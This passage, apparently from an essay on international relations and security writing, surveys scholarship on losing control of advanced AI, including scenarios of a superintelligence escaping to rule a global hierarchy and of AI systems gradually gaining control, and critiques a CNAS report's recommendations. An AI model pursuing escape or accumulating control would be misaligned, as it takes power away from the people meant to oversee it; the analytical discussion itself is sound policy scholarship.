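A few writers have begun to change the theories themselves. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace anarchy, the starting point of most IR theory, with a hierarchy that it ruled. If the superintelligence escaped, it might be at the top instead. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare AI to the Soviet political system. People gave the party control over their property and speech, and in time its leaders ran the system mainly to keep it going, without anyone fully controlling it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the comparison to distinguish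 between losing control *of* an AI that breaks out and losing control *to* AI systems that people have gradually put in charge. Political scientists who study how institutions depart from their founders' intentions could take this idea much further.

Most security writing has not gone that far. RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology have devoted whole reports to loss of control, but broader studies usually treat it as one danger among several, and it has little effect on their recommendations. The CNAS report on superpowers and AGI is typical. Loss of control is part of one of its five mechanisms, but none of the nine recommendations in its summary is specifically about keeping or regaining control of an AI. The closest are a diplomatic channel with China and better tracking of the most advanced systems. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI technology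 if China gets it first. This advice makes sense if the main danger is falling behind, but if China were struggling to control its AGI, stealing it could give the United States the same problem.
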